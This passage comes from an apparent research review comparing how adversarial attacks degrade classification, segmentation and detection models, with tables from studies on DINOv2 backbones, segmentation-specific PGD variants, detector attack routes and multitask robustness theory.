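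D and a similar ratio for the size of the change together explained 56% to 85% of the variation between backbones with linear heads, and 5% to 52% after fine-tuning. With only eight backbones, two random predictors would explain 29% on average. The analysis supports the idea that a linear head can amplify an attack. Nobody has yet repeated it for the much larger heads of DeepLabV3+ or Faster R-CNN, where the claim about overriding needs support.

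### Attacking the backbone without the head

If the head were the main weakness, an attack that ignored it should do much less harm. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, tested this on DINOv2. Their attack uses PGD to find an image whose features point as far as possible from the original ones:

minimise cos(f(x + δ) − μ, f(x) − μ)

The vector μ is the average feature over a set of training images. Subtracting it is necessary because some backbones' features all point in roughly the same direction, which would make every cosine close to 1.

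DINOv2 is a vision transformer that divides an image into small squares and computes a feature vector for each square (a patch token) and one for the whole image (the class token). Patch tokens are unrelated to adversarial patches. Pulfer and colleagues attacked the tokens directly and compared the harm with that of ordinary attacks on each head. They gave every perturbation the same root-mean-square size, about 2.55/255. The table gives the results for the small DINOv2 model on Pascal VOC.

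| Target of the attack | Classification accuracy | Segmentation mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.3 | 81.4 |
| Classification head | 0.0 | 19.8 |
| Segmentation head | 40.6 | 9.2 |
| Patch tokens, no head | 0.1 | 11.6 |

The attack on the patch tokens did almost as much damage to each task as the attack designed for that task. With these small heads, attacking the backbone is enough to break both tasks, and the attacker gains little from knowing the head. DeepLabV3+ and Faster R-CNN process the features much further, so they could add weaknesses of their own.

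An attack on the classifier also reduced the segmentation model's mIoU by 76%, while an attack on the segmentation model reduced the classifier's accuracy by 58%. The next larger DINOv2 model showed the same asymmetry. This may be because the segmentation attack concentrates on the patch tokens and changes the class token less, but Pulfer and colleagues did not test this explanation.

In *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks*, Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2024) tested a defence that protects only the features, not the head. They used DeACL to fine-tune a DINO backbone so that an attacked image produces nearly the same features as the clean one. They then trained linear heads on the backbone and attacked both the features and the heads, with ε = 8/255. Scores range from 0 to 1.

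| Test | Clean | Attack on the features | Attack on the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-100, accuracy | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.03 |
| STL10, accuracy | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.23 |
| ADE20K, mIoU | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Cityscapes, mIoU | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Pascal VOC, mIoU | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

The hardened backbone withstood much of the attack on its features in both tasks, but an attacker who used the head's loss still found perturbations that worked. The head matters because the attacker can use its loss to find small feature changes that alter the output, even when large changes are hard to produce. STL10 was a partial exception, perhaps because its images come from ImageNet, on which Kowalczuk and colleagues had hardened the backbone.

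Hardening also reduced performance on clean images more for segmentation than for classification. On Cityscapes, mIoU fell by a fifth, from 0.45 to 0.36, whereas none of the three classifiers lost more than about 5% of its accuracy.

### The same attack on both tasks

Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) provide the closest match between tasks in *Dithering Defense*. They attacked classification and segmentation models on Pascal VOC that shared one frozen DINOv2 backbone. Both attacks used 50-step PGD with ε = 3/255, the same step size and a cross-entropy loss. Classification accuracy fell from 94.9% to 0.0%, and segmentation mIoU fell from 79.3 to 10.5, a relative drop of 87%.

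The classifier lost more, but a score of zero doesn't show how much more, because the attack might have reached zero with a third of the budget. Belousov and colleagues also tested attacks that didn't account for processing applied to the images before they reached the model. Various kinds of processing weakened the attack enough to leave both scores above zero.

| Processing | Accuracy, clean → attacked | Relative drop | mIoU, clean → attacked | Relative drop |
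|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9 → 0.0 | 100% | 79.3 → 10.5 | 87% |
| Mirroring the image | 94.8 → 31.5 | 67% | 79.1 → 46.8 | 41% |
| JPEG compression | 94.6 → 52.7 | 44% | 78.6 → 57.8 | 26% |
| Blur | 90.8 → 88.6 | 2% | 71.2 → 69.4 | 2% |

The classifier still lost the larger share after mirroring and compression. These rows give only a rough comparison of the tasks, because they also depend on how well each perturbation survives the processing. A perturbation tuned to two hundred thousand pixel labels might survive JPEG compression better or worse than one tuned to a single label.

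Part of the gap may also come from the scoring, because mIoU gives partial credit for an image and accuracy does not.

Kowalczuk and colleagues used a larger budget, 8/255, and replaced PGD with SegPGD for segmentation, which initially gives more weight to pixels the model still labels correctly. With ordinary DINO and DINOv2 backbones, accuracy fell to 0.00 on all three classification datasets, and mIoU fell to between 0.00 and 0.06 on the three segmentation datasets. Because both tasks failed almost completely at this budget, the results do not show which is more vulnerable.

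Other tasks are no more robust on a shared backbone. The PGD attack of Belousov and colleagues raised the error in estimating the distance to objects from 0.55 to 6.41. It also reduced the score for image retrieval, which searches a collection for pictures of the same building, from 84.5 to 0.5 on a retrieval-specific version of mAP.

### What a public backbone gives the attacker

An attack computed on the public version of DINOv2 may fail against a semi-supervised model built on it. Pulfer and colleagues made adversarial images with the original DINOv2 and tested them on classifiers that used it in different ways. Accuracy on these images was 0.2% with the backbone unchanged and 10.4% with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. With full fine-tuning, accuracy was 92.4%. Two other self-supervised backbones, MAE and MSN, gave similar results.

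If this carries over to segmentation and detection, a semi-supervised model's vulnerability could depend more on whether its backbone is frozen or fine-tuned than on the number of labels. Pulfer and colleagues tested it only in classification, with a backbone fine-tuned on ImageNet's full set of labels. Training on 92 labelled images might change the weights less and leave the attack more effective. Fine-tuning also does not protect against an attacker who obtains the final weights. A white-box attack reduced the accuracy of Ye and colleagues' fully trained FixMatch classifiers to zero.

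The risk extends beyond DINOv2 to CLIP, which can classify photographs without further training by matching them to written class names. Pulfer and colleagues cut CLIP's accuracy from 56% to 0.03% by attacking only its image features. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) presents another attack that works without knowledge of the task, designed for transformer backbones.

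### Two opposite orders

In the direct test on semi-supervised models, the ranges that Jo, Kim and Suh give in their text show that classification suffered most and segmentation least. The averages of Çağatan and colleagues, from experiments with shared ResNet-50 backbones, show the reverse order, with classification suffering least. The table shows how the relative drops in the shared-backbone experiments depend on the attack. It omits the hardened backbone and the processed images.

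| Experiment | Classification | Segmentation | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Çağatan and colleagues, average of all attacks | 46–57% | 73–84% | 50–85% |
| The same backbones, PGD only (ε = 1 on ImageNet) | 98–100% | 81–88% | 6–56%, patch |
| Belousov and colleagues, PGD at 3/255 | 100% | 87% | not tested |
| Pulfer and colleagues, small DINOv2, attack on each head | 100% | 89% | not tested |
| Kowalczuk and colleagues, PGD or SegPGD at 8/255 | 100% | 87–100% | not tested |

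Counting only the PGD results of Çağatan and colleagues reverses the order of vulnerability. On the same eight backbones, classification becomes the most fragile task and detection the least. The comparison is still uneven, because they list attack budgets only for the classification tests, and the detection attack is a patch.

In all three DINOv2 experiments, classification lost at least as much as segmentation. The experiments are not fully independent, since Belousov and Pulfer worked on two of them together, and all three used attack budgets that drove accuracy to zero. Results for the hardened DINO backbone suggest that segmentation loses more. Under the attack on its features, the classifiers lost 14% to 24% of their accuracy and the segmentation models lost 14% to 42% of their mIoU. This comparison is also flawed, because Kowalczuk and colleagues attacked the class token for classification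 and the patch tokens for segmentation.

The order of vulnerability therefore seems to depend more on the attack, the budget and the score than on fixed properties of the tasks. There is even less evidence for detection, because no shared-backbone experiment has attacked a detector with a small change to the whole image. A fair test would run PGD on all three heads of one frozen backbone and raise the budget gradually from well below 1/255. On ImageNet, a budget of probably 0.25/255 roughly halved the accuracy of these undefended classifiers, so most of the useful measurements would lie near that value.

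## Task-specific attacks tested on fully supervised models

A model can keep a high score under attack because it is robust or because the attack is weak. Early studies applied PGD to segmentation by averaging the loss over all pixels. According to *TsallisPGD*, their results led to the mistaken belief that segmentation models are inherently more robust than classifiers. Researchers have since built stronger attacks for segmentation and detection, and tested them mostly on fully supervised models. These models are a useful control because if changing only the attack reduces a supervised model's score from respectable to zero, the same could happen to a semi-supervised model tested only with FGSM or plain PGD.

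### Why plain PGD wastes effort on segmentation

An attack on a segmentation model has to change 100,000 or more decisions with a single perturbation, and a change that raises the loss at one pixel may lower it at another. PGD handles this by adding up the gradients of all N pixels:

∇ₓL = (1/N) · Σ ∇ₓLₐ, summed over the pixels a

Pixels do not contribute equally to the gradient. If the model gives a pixel's true class probability p, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the model's score for that class has size 1 − p. A correctly classified pixel with p = 0.9 therefore contributes 0.10, while a misclassified pixel with p = 0.01 contributes 0.99. As a result, PGD mostly increases the loss on pixels that are already wrong. This problem does not arise in classification, where the loss on an image has one term and the attack has succeeded once the prediction is wrong.

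Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, split the loss into two parts, one for the pixels that are still right and one for those already wrong:

L = ((1 − λ)/N) · Σ Lⱼ (right pixels) + (λ/N) · Σ Lₖ (wrong pixels)

λ(t) = (t − 1) / 2T

Here t is the current step and T is the total number of steps. At the first step λ is 0, so only correctly labelled pixels count. By the last step λ is almost 1/2, so correctly and wrongly labelled pixels have nearly equal weight, as in PGD. Ignoring the wrongly labelled pixels throughout works less well, because later changes to the image can make the model label them correctly again.

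CosPGD, a later attack, needs no schedule. It multiplies each pixel's loss by the cosine similarity between the predicted probabilities and the true label, encoded as a vector with 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The cosine is close to 1 for a confident correct prediction and close to 0 for a confident wrong one.

TsallisPGD replaces the cross-entropy itself:

L_q(p) = (1 − p^(1−q)) / (1 − q)

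The gradient of this loss with respect to p is p^(1−q) times the gradient of the cross-entropy. When q = −2, the attack concentrates on pixels with p around 0.75. When q = 1, the loss is the cross-entropy. TsallisPGD raises q steadily from −2 to 1 during the attack, so it starts with pixels classified correctly with high confidence and moves on to less confident ones.

The table applies these formulas to the two example pixels, assuming two classes and treating CosPGD's weights as fixed. Only the ratio within each row matters, because PGD uses the sign of the total gradient, not its size.

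| Attack | Pixel still right (p = 0.9) | Pixel already wrong (p = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| SegPGD, first step | 0.10 | 0 |
| SegPGD, last of 100 steps | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| CosPGD | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| TsallisPGD, first step | 0.07 | almost 0 |
| TsallisPGD, last step | 0.10 | 0.99 |

### How much the stronger attacks gain

In the published TsallisPGD comparison, every attack runs for 300 steps and chooses step sizes the same way, so only the loss differs. The table shows the mIoU remaining on Pascal VOC after each attack for two supervised models, an ordinary PSPNet with a ResNet-50 backbone and an adversarially trained UPerNet with a ConvNeXt-T backbone.

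| Model | Budget | Clean | PGD | SegPGD | CosPGD | TsallisPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet | 0.25/255 | 85.9 | 22.1 | 14.4 | 13.9 | 12.9 |
| PSPNet | 0.5/255 | 85.9 | 11.2 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| PSPNet | 1/255 | 85.9 | 7.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Robust UPerNet | 4/255 | 75.2 | 65.5 | 64.7 | 65.0 | 64.7 |
| Robust UPerNet | 8/255 | 75.2 | 45.8 | 39.1 | 40.1 | 39.0 |
| Robust UPerNet | 12/255 | 75.2 | 23.2 | 11.6 | 12.6 | 9.7 |

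On the robust UPerNet, the new losses gain almost nothing at 4/255 but cut the remaining mIoU by roughly half at 12/255. This fits the explanation that PGD wastes effort on pixels that are already wrong, since under PGD the model mislabels only 11% of pixels at 4/255 but about half at 12/255.

The ordinary PSPNet fails under every attack. Even plain PGD removes three quarters of its mIoU with a perturbation of a quarter of one intensity level. A better attack therefore changes the assessment of robust models more than that of undefended ones, where it mainly removes the last few points of mIoU.

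Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, combined three attacks into an ensemble called SEA:

- One maximises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the prediction and the true label. Its gradient shrinks to zero as p approaches 0, so confidently wrong pixels stop mattering.
- Another uses the cross-entropy but leaves out every pixel that is already wrong.
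- The last does the same but divides each pixel's loss by the number of training pixels of its class, so that rare classes count as much as common ones.

The class-balanced attack targets mIoU. An attacker cannot maximise the damage to mIoU one image at a time, because the usual score pools the pixel counts of the whole dataset. Croce and colleagues therefore use an upper bound. Dropping the false positives from the denominator of the IoU can only increase it:

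IoU(c) = TP / (TP + FP + FN) ≤ TP / (TP + FN)

The right-hand side is the share of class c's pixels that the model labels correctly, and an attack can lower this image by image. On the robust UPerNet at 12/255, the balanced attack lowered mIoU more than the unbalanced version did (to 6.7, compared with 10.3), but it lowered pixel accuracy less (to 36.9%, compared with 31.5%).

Each attack in SEA runs for 300 steps: 90 at twice the permitted budget, 90 at one and a half times the budget and 120 at the real one. Whenever the budget drops, the attack shrinks its current perturbation to fit. This worked better than restarting the attack or running all 300 steps at the real budget. SEA then chooses among the results of its three attacks for each image. For mIoU, it swaps one image's attack at a time and keeps the swap if the pooled score falls.

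In the TsallisPGD comparison, SEA reduced the robust UPerNet's mIoU to 5.5 at 12/255, while plain PGD reduced it to 23.2. Some of SEA's advantage comes from extra computation, since it uses three times as many steps.

Step sizes and the starting budget also affect the result greatly, so a test that names only its attack leaves out much of what determines the outcome. Croce and colleagues measured an mIoU of 26.4 for the same model under CosPGD, but it was 12.6 in the later comparison, where CosPGD also used the shrinking budget and adaptive step sizes. CosPGD's loss function was therefore better than its first result against SEA suggested.

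### A robust model that turned out not to be

One supervised model can illustrate the whole range. DDC-AT is an early form of adversarial training for segmentation, and its developers released a PSPNet trained with it on Pascal VOC. Gu and colleagues attacked this model with PGD, and Croce and colleagues used the other attacks in the table, all at 8/255.

| Attack | Remaining mIoU |
|---|---|
| None | 76 |
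| PGD, 10 steps | 28.5 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 10.5 |
| CosPGD, 300 steps | 3.2 |
| SegPGD, 300 steps | 1.3 |
| SEA | 0.0 |

The two groups processed the images slightly differently, but that cannot explain a fall from 28.5 to 0. An ordinary PSPNet kept 5.2 mIoU after ten steps of PGD, so a researcher who ran only that attack would have concluded that DDC-AT had made the model far more robust.

Gu and colleagues trained another PSPNet on Cityscapes with three-step PGD. Its mIoU was 28.8 after ten attack steps but only 4.0 after 100. A third PSPNet, trained with seven-step PGD, scored 26.0 after ten steps and 22.8 after 100, so the ten-step test wrongly ranked the three-step model as more robust.

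Halmosi and colleagues tested 22 adversarially trained segmentation models with ten attacks at a perturbation size of 8/255 and kept the most damaging result for each image. Pixel accuracy fell to about 0.5% or less in all twelve models trained on batches of half clean and half attacked images, which was the usual method at the time.

The table shows image-wise mIoU, which is calculated for each image and then averaged, for two DeepLabv3 models on Cityscapes. No single attack would have been enough to test them. DAG is the older attack that Rony and colleagues had found to need very large perturbations. PAdam-CE, developed by Halmosi and colleagues, keeps the standard cross-entropy loss but replaces PGD's update rule with Adam, a widely used optimiser.

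| Attack | DDC-AT | PGD training, attacked images only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6 | 33.4 |
| DAG, small steps | 45.3 | 33.5 |
| PAdam-CE | 1.1 | 20.7 |
| Jensen–Shannon attack from SEA | 0.7 | 17.2 |
| Best of ten attacks per image | 0.0 | 15.9 |

The DDC-AT model appears more robust than the other model under DAG, but under the other attacks it fails almost completely, while the other model keeps about half of its score. Testing with a weak attack can therefore reverse a ranking as well as overstate every score. PAdam-CE's success also shows that plain cross-entropy can break a model if the optimiser is good enough, so the waste described above slows an attack but does not always stop it.

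### Small objects disappear first

The most robust models that Halmosi and colleagues tested were two released by Croce and colleagues. The larger one's pixel accuracy fell only from 93.1% to 70.6% under the ten attacks, which looks like substantial robustness. The smaller one is the UPerNet with a ConvNeXt-T backbone discussed above, and its results depend heavily on the score:

| Score | Clean | Attacked | Relative drop |
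|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel accuracy, background excluded | 86.4 | 53.0 | 39% |
| Pooled mIoU | 72.1 | 32.8 | 55% |
| Image-wise mIoU | 74.1 | 13.2 | 82% |

Background makes up 74% of the pixels in Pascal VOC's validation images, so a model can keep a high pixel accuracy by labelling the background correctly. The gap between the two versions of mIoU comes from differences in object size. In one pair of photographs, the attacks removed several small birds completely from the segmentation but left much of a large one. Halmosi and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes these models more robust on large objects at the expense of small ones.

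A PSPNet trained only on images attacked with SegPGD had a pooled mIoU under attack of 5.9, less than a fifth of the UPerNet's. Its image-wise mIoU was 13.3, almost the same as the UPerNet's 13.2. On a typical image the two models did about equally badly, and the UPerNet's advantage in the pooled score came mostly from large objects.

### Routes of attack on a detector

A detector makes several kinds of prediction, and an attacker can target any of them. Nguyen and colleagues sort the published attacks by the component they target:

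- **Class scores.** Raising the score of a wrong class makes the detector mislabel an object. Lowering every class score, or raising the score for background, makes the object vanish.
- **Objectness.** Some detectors also estimate whether a box contains any object at all. Lowering this estimate hides real objects, and raising it creates false ones.
- **Box positions.** The attack shifts or resizes boxes until they no longer overlap their objects enough to count.
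- **Proposals.** Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions that may contain objects, then classify them. If the proposals miss an object, the second stage has little chance of finding it.
- **Suppression of duplicates.** An attack can shrink the boxes so that they no longer overlap. Non-maximum suppression then fails to remove the duplicates, and the detector returns a crowd of false detections. The extra boxes can also slow the detector down.

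Some attack routes exist only in certain detectors. DETR, for example, is a transformer that predicts a fixed set of boxes directly and does not use non-maximum suppression. An attack built for one architecture may therefore fail on another because the component it targets is missing, and such a failure does not show that the second detector is robust.

The routes also differ in how much they lower mAP. Nguyen and colleagues attacked two older detectors on the 5,000 COCO validation images using TOG, a white-box attack with several versions, at a budget of 10/255. The untargeted version attacks class scores, objectness and box positions together. The vanishing version is designed only to hide objects. The table gives mAP, apparently at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

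| Detector | Clean | Untargeted, 1 step | Untargeted, 10 steps | Vanishing, 1 step | Vanishing, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 58.1 | 48.3 | 25.8 | 44.8 | 40.2 |
| YOLOv3 | 52.8 | 45.0 | 21.7 | 39.9 | 32.1 |

The object-hiding attack did more damage than the untargeted attack with one step, but with ten steps the untargeted attack did far more, removing 56% of Faster R-CNN's mAP and 59% of YOLOv3's. A version that creates false boxes reduced YOLOv3's mAP only to 38.3 in ten steps, partly because mAP hardly changes if the false boxes have low scores.

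### Are newer detectors more robust?

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that newer detectors may be more robust, but they tested the newer ones only with EBAD, an attack designed to transfer from a group of surrogate detectors to an unknown one. The surrogates in this test were Faster R-CNN, YOLOv3, FCOS and SSD, all older designs. The table shows relative drops in percent. Small objects cover less than 32 by 32 pixels, and large ones more than 96 by 96.

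| Detector | Random noise | EBAD, all objects | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 5.3 | 23.3 | 33.0 | 25.9 | 20.9 |
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 5.5 | 25.5 | 33.2 | 27.3 | 26.9 |
| Grounding DINO, Swin-B | 2.5 | 6.1 | 14.2 | 8.0 | 3.5 |

Grounding DINO, a recent detector that also learned from text, lost about a quarter as much as Faster R-CNN. Some of the difference may come from the surrogates, one of which was another Faster R-CNN. When the surrogates were YOLOv3 and GLIP, a newer detector trained on images and text, the gap was smaller, with drops of 12.2% for Faster R-CNN and 4.9% for Grounding DINO.

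However, EBAD is a poor test of the worst case. With full access to Faster R-CNN, it removed only 22% of the mAP in ten steps, while TOG removed 56%. EBAD did slightly better with one step than with ten. In a test on 500 images, it reduced DETR's mAP by 8.0% using DETR's own gradients and by 8.8% using those of RetinaNet, an older detector. With four surrogates, it removed 25.5% on the full set of images. An attacker with the model's own gradients should do at least as well as one without them, so the 8.0% reduction reflects a failed attack more than a robust detector.

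Scores fell most on small objects in all three detectors, as they did in segmentation. These drops are relative, and detectors usually score lower on small objects even without an attack, so the difference in absolute points would be smaller.

### SemSegBench and DetecBench

*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) covers far more models than the studies above, with 2,052 evaluations of 76 segmentation models and 4,087 of 61 detectors. It also tests them on image corruptions such as noise, blur and fog. For segmentation, it uses PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD with 20 steps and records the worst result. For detectors, the main analysis uses only PGD and its close relative BIM.

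Almost every segmentation model failed at 8/255, a limit on the largest change to any pixel value. The benchmark also includes attacks that instead limit the Euclidean length of the perturbation. Under that limit, models with higher clean mIoU also tended to keep more of it. Some large transformer models, such as SegFormer, withstood these attacks to some extent, although they had failed under the per-pixel limit.

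In the benchmark, detectors' clean mAP was at most weakly linked to their mAP under attack. GLIP, RTMDet and DDQ-DETR did comparatively well, but only with large backbones. TOOD, a one-stage detector, was among the more robust models with a Swin-B backbone and among the least robust with ConvNeXt-B. By contrast, models with better clean performance also tended to be more robust to corruptions. In both tasks, transformer backbones handled corruptions better than convolutional ones, but they were only slightly more robust to attacks on detectors.

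The benchmark's designers left out attacks made for detectors because many work only on certain architectures. They argue that a generic attack is enough to compare models, even if it overstates how robust each one is. Halmosi and colleagues' DeepLabv3 results give reason to doubt this, because changing the attack reversed the order of two models. PGD is a much better attack than DAG, so the benchmark's rankings are probably less distorted, but the size of the distortion will remain unknown until someone repeats part of the benchmark with stronger attacks on detectors.

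### Semi-supervised results under FGSM and plain PGD

Among the semi-supervised results, those for classification are the least distorted by the use of weak attacks. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, AutoAttack reduced FixMatch's accuracy to zero, so a stronger attack could not have lowered it further. No one has given semi-supervised detectors or segmentation models an equally demanding test.

In Jo, Kim and Suh's white-box FGSM tests, the semi-supervised segmentation models appeared the most robust, losing 43% to 53% of their mIoU. But Gu and colleagues warn that single-step attacks are not effective enough against segmentation models. In their tests, ten steps of white-box PGD at 8/255 reduced an ordinary supervised PSPNet's mIoU on Pascal VOC by 93% from a clean score of 76.6. The semi-supervised segmentation models would probably have lost much more under this attack than they did under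 FGSM. Their apparent advantage over the classifiers and detectors is therefore weak evidence that segmentation is inherently less vulnerable.

The same doubt applies to experiments with a shared backbone. When Belousov and colleagues ran plain PGD at 3/255 on models built on DINOv2, the classifier's accuracy fell to zero, but the segmentation model kept an mIoU of 10.5. In the TsallisPGD comparison, the supervised PSPNet kept an mIoU of 7.3 under plain PGD at 1/255 but only 0.1 under TsallisPGD. TsallisPGD may remove the DINOv2 model's last 10 points just as easily.

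At smaller budgets, the choice of attack could affect which task seems more fragile. The classifiers of Çağatan and colleagues lost 40% to 66% of their accuracy on ImageNet to PGD at what was probably 0.25/255. At that budget, the PSPNet's pixel accuracy fell by 48% under plain PGD, in the lower part of the classifiers' range, and by 65% under TsallisPGD, almost at the top. Its mIoU fell by 74% and 85%, which would make segmentation seem more fragile under either attack. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different images and numbers of steps, but changing the attack and score makes as much difference as changing the task.

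The number of attack steps matters particularly for detectors. TOG's untargeted attack did more than three times as much damage to Faster R-CNN in ten steps as in one. In Jo, Kim and Suh's experiments, the damage to semi-supervised detectors was still growing between 10 and 100 steps, so their FGSM results, and probably their 10-step results, understate the vulnerability.

Testing a detector only with attacks computed on a surrogate can also underestimate its vulnerability. Of the seven detectors that Nguyen and colleagues compared under EBAD, a small YOLOv3 lost the most mAP (43%) to an attack computed from its own gradients, but the least (4% on average) to attacks computed on other detectors. A semi-supervised detector that withstands a surrogate's attack could be just as vulnerable to an attacker who obtains its weights.

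The patch results of Chen and colleagues need similar caution. DPatch normally takes thousands of steps, but Nguyen and colleagues ran it for only ten and measured a 6% drop on Faster R-CNN. DPatch also works better when the patch is placed where there are objects, and Chen and colleagues placed theirs in a corner.

SEA can already test segmentation models trained with pseudo-labels, since it needs only a model's gradients and labelled test images. Running it on the pairs of models that Landgraf and colleagues trained, at budgets from about 0.25/255 to 1/255, would be a stronger test than plain PGD. Also reporting image-wise mIoU would show whether a model maintains its overall score while segmenting small objects poorly. Detection has no equally established ensemble of attacks, so a comparable study would have to combine several types of attack and check that more steps no longer lower the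 mAP.

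## Theoretical explanations for the differences between tasks

Early studies found segmentation models robust partly because the attacks they used were weak. The structure of the tasks may explain some of the remaining robustness. A perturbation that has to change many outputs at once may change each of them less. Detectors and segmentation models also use a wide area of the image to label each object or pixel, so a change in one corner can alter the output in another. Both explanations concern the task and the network, so they would apply equally to a model trained with full labels.

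Another explanation concerns semi-supervised training itself. Consistency training works best when few examples lie near the boundary between two classes, which is more plausible for whole photographs than for pixels. (Theory about how many examples a robust model needs is a separate matter that bears on adversarial training.)

### Averaging over many outputs

Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, treat every pixel of a segmentation model as a separate task. Suppose the model has M outputs and the attacker tries to raise their average loss. Let rᵢ be the gradient of output i's loss with respect to the image. The gradient of the average loss is then

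R = (1/M) · Σ rᵢ

If the perturbation is very small and its total (Euclidean) length cannot exceed ε, the best attack moves the image along R and raises the average loss by about ε · ‖R‖. The length of R therefore measures how vulnerable the model is. Its square is

‖R‖² = (1/M²) · (Σ ‖rᵢ‖² + Σ rᵢ · rⱼ), with the second sum over all pairs i ≠ j

Now suppose that all the gradients have the same mean squared length σ², and that every pair has correlation ρ, so that rᵢ · rⱼ is ρσ² on average. The first sum has M terms and the second has M(M − 1), which gives

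mean of ‖R‖² = (1/M²) · (Mσ² + M(M − 1)ρσ²) = σ² · (1 + (M − 1)ρ) / M

Compared with the gradient of a single output, the averaged gradient is therefore shorter by the factor

√((1 + (M − 1)ρ) / M)

With M = 1,000 and ρ = 0, the factor is 0.03, so the attack raises the average pixel's loss by only 3% as much as it could raise the loss of a single pixel. The perturbation would have to be about 32 times as long to make up the difference. With ρ = 0.1, the factor is 0.32 and the perturbation would have to be only about three times as long.

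Even a weak correlation removes most of the protection, because the factor never falls below √ρ. For a Cityscapes image, which has 2.1 million pixels, the factor is still 0.32 when ρ = 0.1. The gradients of neighbouring pixels on the same road are probably much more strongly correlated than that.

Mao and colleagues assume that the gradients average to zero "because the model is converged". Convergence makes the gradient with respect to the weights average to roughly zero, but the gradient with respect to the image may not. If darkening a photograph raised the loss at every pixel, for example, the image gradients would share a direction. The derivation still works if ρ includes this shared part, but ρ would be higher.

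The Euclidean limit matters more. If the predictions for two pixels depend on separate halves of the image, their gradients are uncorrelated whichever limit applies. Under a Euclidean limit, the attacker has to divide the budget between the halves, so each pixel's loss rises by only 71% as much as it would if that pixel were attacked alone. Under a per-pixel limit such as 8/255, the attacker can use the full budget in both halves, so neither pixel protects the other. Under the per-pixel limits that most studies use, averaging can therefore protect a model only where its outputs depend on the same parts of the image and attacking each output requires different changes to those parts.

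### Experiments on averaging

Mao and colleagues tested the argument on a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes. They picked random sets of pixels, computed the gradient of the average loss over each set, and averaged the results over 20 random draws. As the sets grew, the gradient became smaller and the model withstood FGSM and PGD better. The gain was fastest for small sets, whose pixels tend to lie far apart, and slowed as the sets included more neighbouring pixels, as the formula predicts for correlated gradients.

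They then trained networks on segmentation together with other tasks, such as estimating depth or reconstructing the image. This time they attacked only one task, a case the derivation does not cover because it assumes an attack on all outputs together. Under 100-step PGD at 4/255 on Cityscapes, adding image reconstruction raised mIoU from 10.15 to 11.22. On Taskonomy, a dataset of indoor scenes with labels for many tasks, adding a second task made the main one more robust in 90 of 110 pairings.

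Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning*, repeated the test on a larger scale, with 935 models trained on combinations of 11 Taskonomy tasks. They confirmed the earlier result under a Euclidean limit, but adding tasks did not reliably help under a per-pixel limit or with budgets above 4/255. When the attack targeted one task, 80% of the multi-task models with larger encoders (ResNet-50 or ResNet-152) were more vulnerable than the corresponding single-task models.

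The contrast between the two limits may be partly due to the size of the perturbations. Ghamizi and colleagues give 8/255 as the budget for both. In a 256 by 256 pixel colour image, changing every value by 8/255 produces a perturbation about 440 times as long as a Euclidean budget of 8/255 allows. If both budgets use the same scale, the Euclidean attacks were tiny, and the averaging argument should work best for tiny perturbations.

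They also tested whether changing each task's weight in the training loss would help. They measured vulnerability as the increase in error under attack divided by the clean error, where the error for segmentation is one minus the IoU. A value of 0.82 means the error grew by 82%. The table shows the results for segmentation, with ranges over four choices of second task.

| Attack | Segmentation alone | Second task, equal weights | Second task, tuned weights |
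|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 25 steps | 0.82 | 0.86–0.97 | 0.52–0.58 |
| Auto-PGD | 0.89 | 0.88–0.92 | 0.88–0.93 |
| WGD | 0.90 | 0.90–0.91 | 0.91–0.94 |

Under plain PGD, tuned task weights seem to make the model much more robust. The advantage disappears under Auto-PGD, which adapts its step size as it runs, and under WGD, an attack by Ghamizi and colleagues that rebalances the tasks at every step. The tuned weights had made the gradients harder for PGD to use, but the adversarial examples still existed.

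Ghamizi and colleagues argue that the vulnerability of each task matters more than the number of tasks. They prove that, with equal weights, adding a task can raise the model's first-order vulnerability by at most

ε · (mean gradient length of the new task + largest mean gradient length among the old tasks)

The number of tasks does not appear in this bound. Because it is an upper bound, it does not establish that vulnerability will rise, but a small example shows how it can. If two tasks have uncorrelated gradients of lengths 1 and 3, their averaged gradient has length √(1 + 9)/2, or about 1.58. A model for both tasks is therefore more vulnerable than one for the robust task alone (length 1), but less vulnerable than one for the fragile task alone (length 3). In the experiments, segmentation contributed most to the increase in vulnerability in all four task combinations that the paper shows.

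This objection is weaker for the pixels of a single segmentation model, which share one loss function and so have more similar gradients than depth estimation and segmentation do. The failures at larger budgets are a stronger objection to the averaging argument, because they suggest that its approximation becomes inaccurate.

### Why many-step attacks escape the argument

The derivation assumes that the gradient at the clean image stays the same over the whole perturbation, but in a deep network it can change a great deal. For example, when an attack lowers the probability of a pixel's true class from 0.999 to 0.5, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to that class's score becomes 500 times as large. The gradient at the clean image may therefore be small only because the model is confident.

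PGD recomputes the gradient at every step, so it can follow the gradient as it grows. Each step uses only the gradient's sign, so a small gradient doesn't make the step smaller. The gradient directions can also change between steps, and pixels whose gradients conflicted at first may later respond to the same perturbation. Attacks designed for segmentation also focus less than plain PGD on pixels that are already misclassified, so they don't have to raise every pixel's loss throughout the attack.

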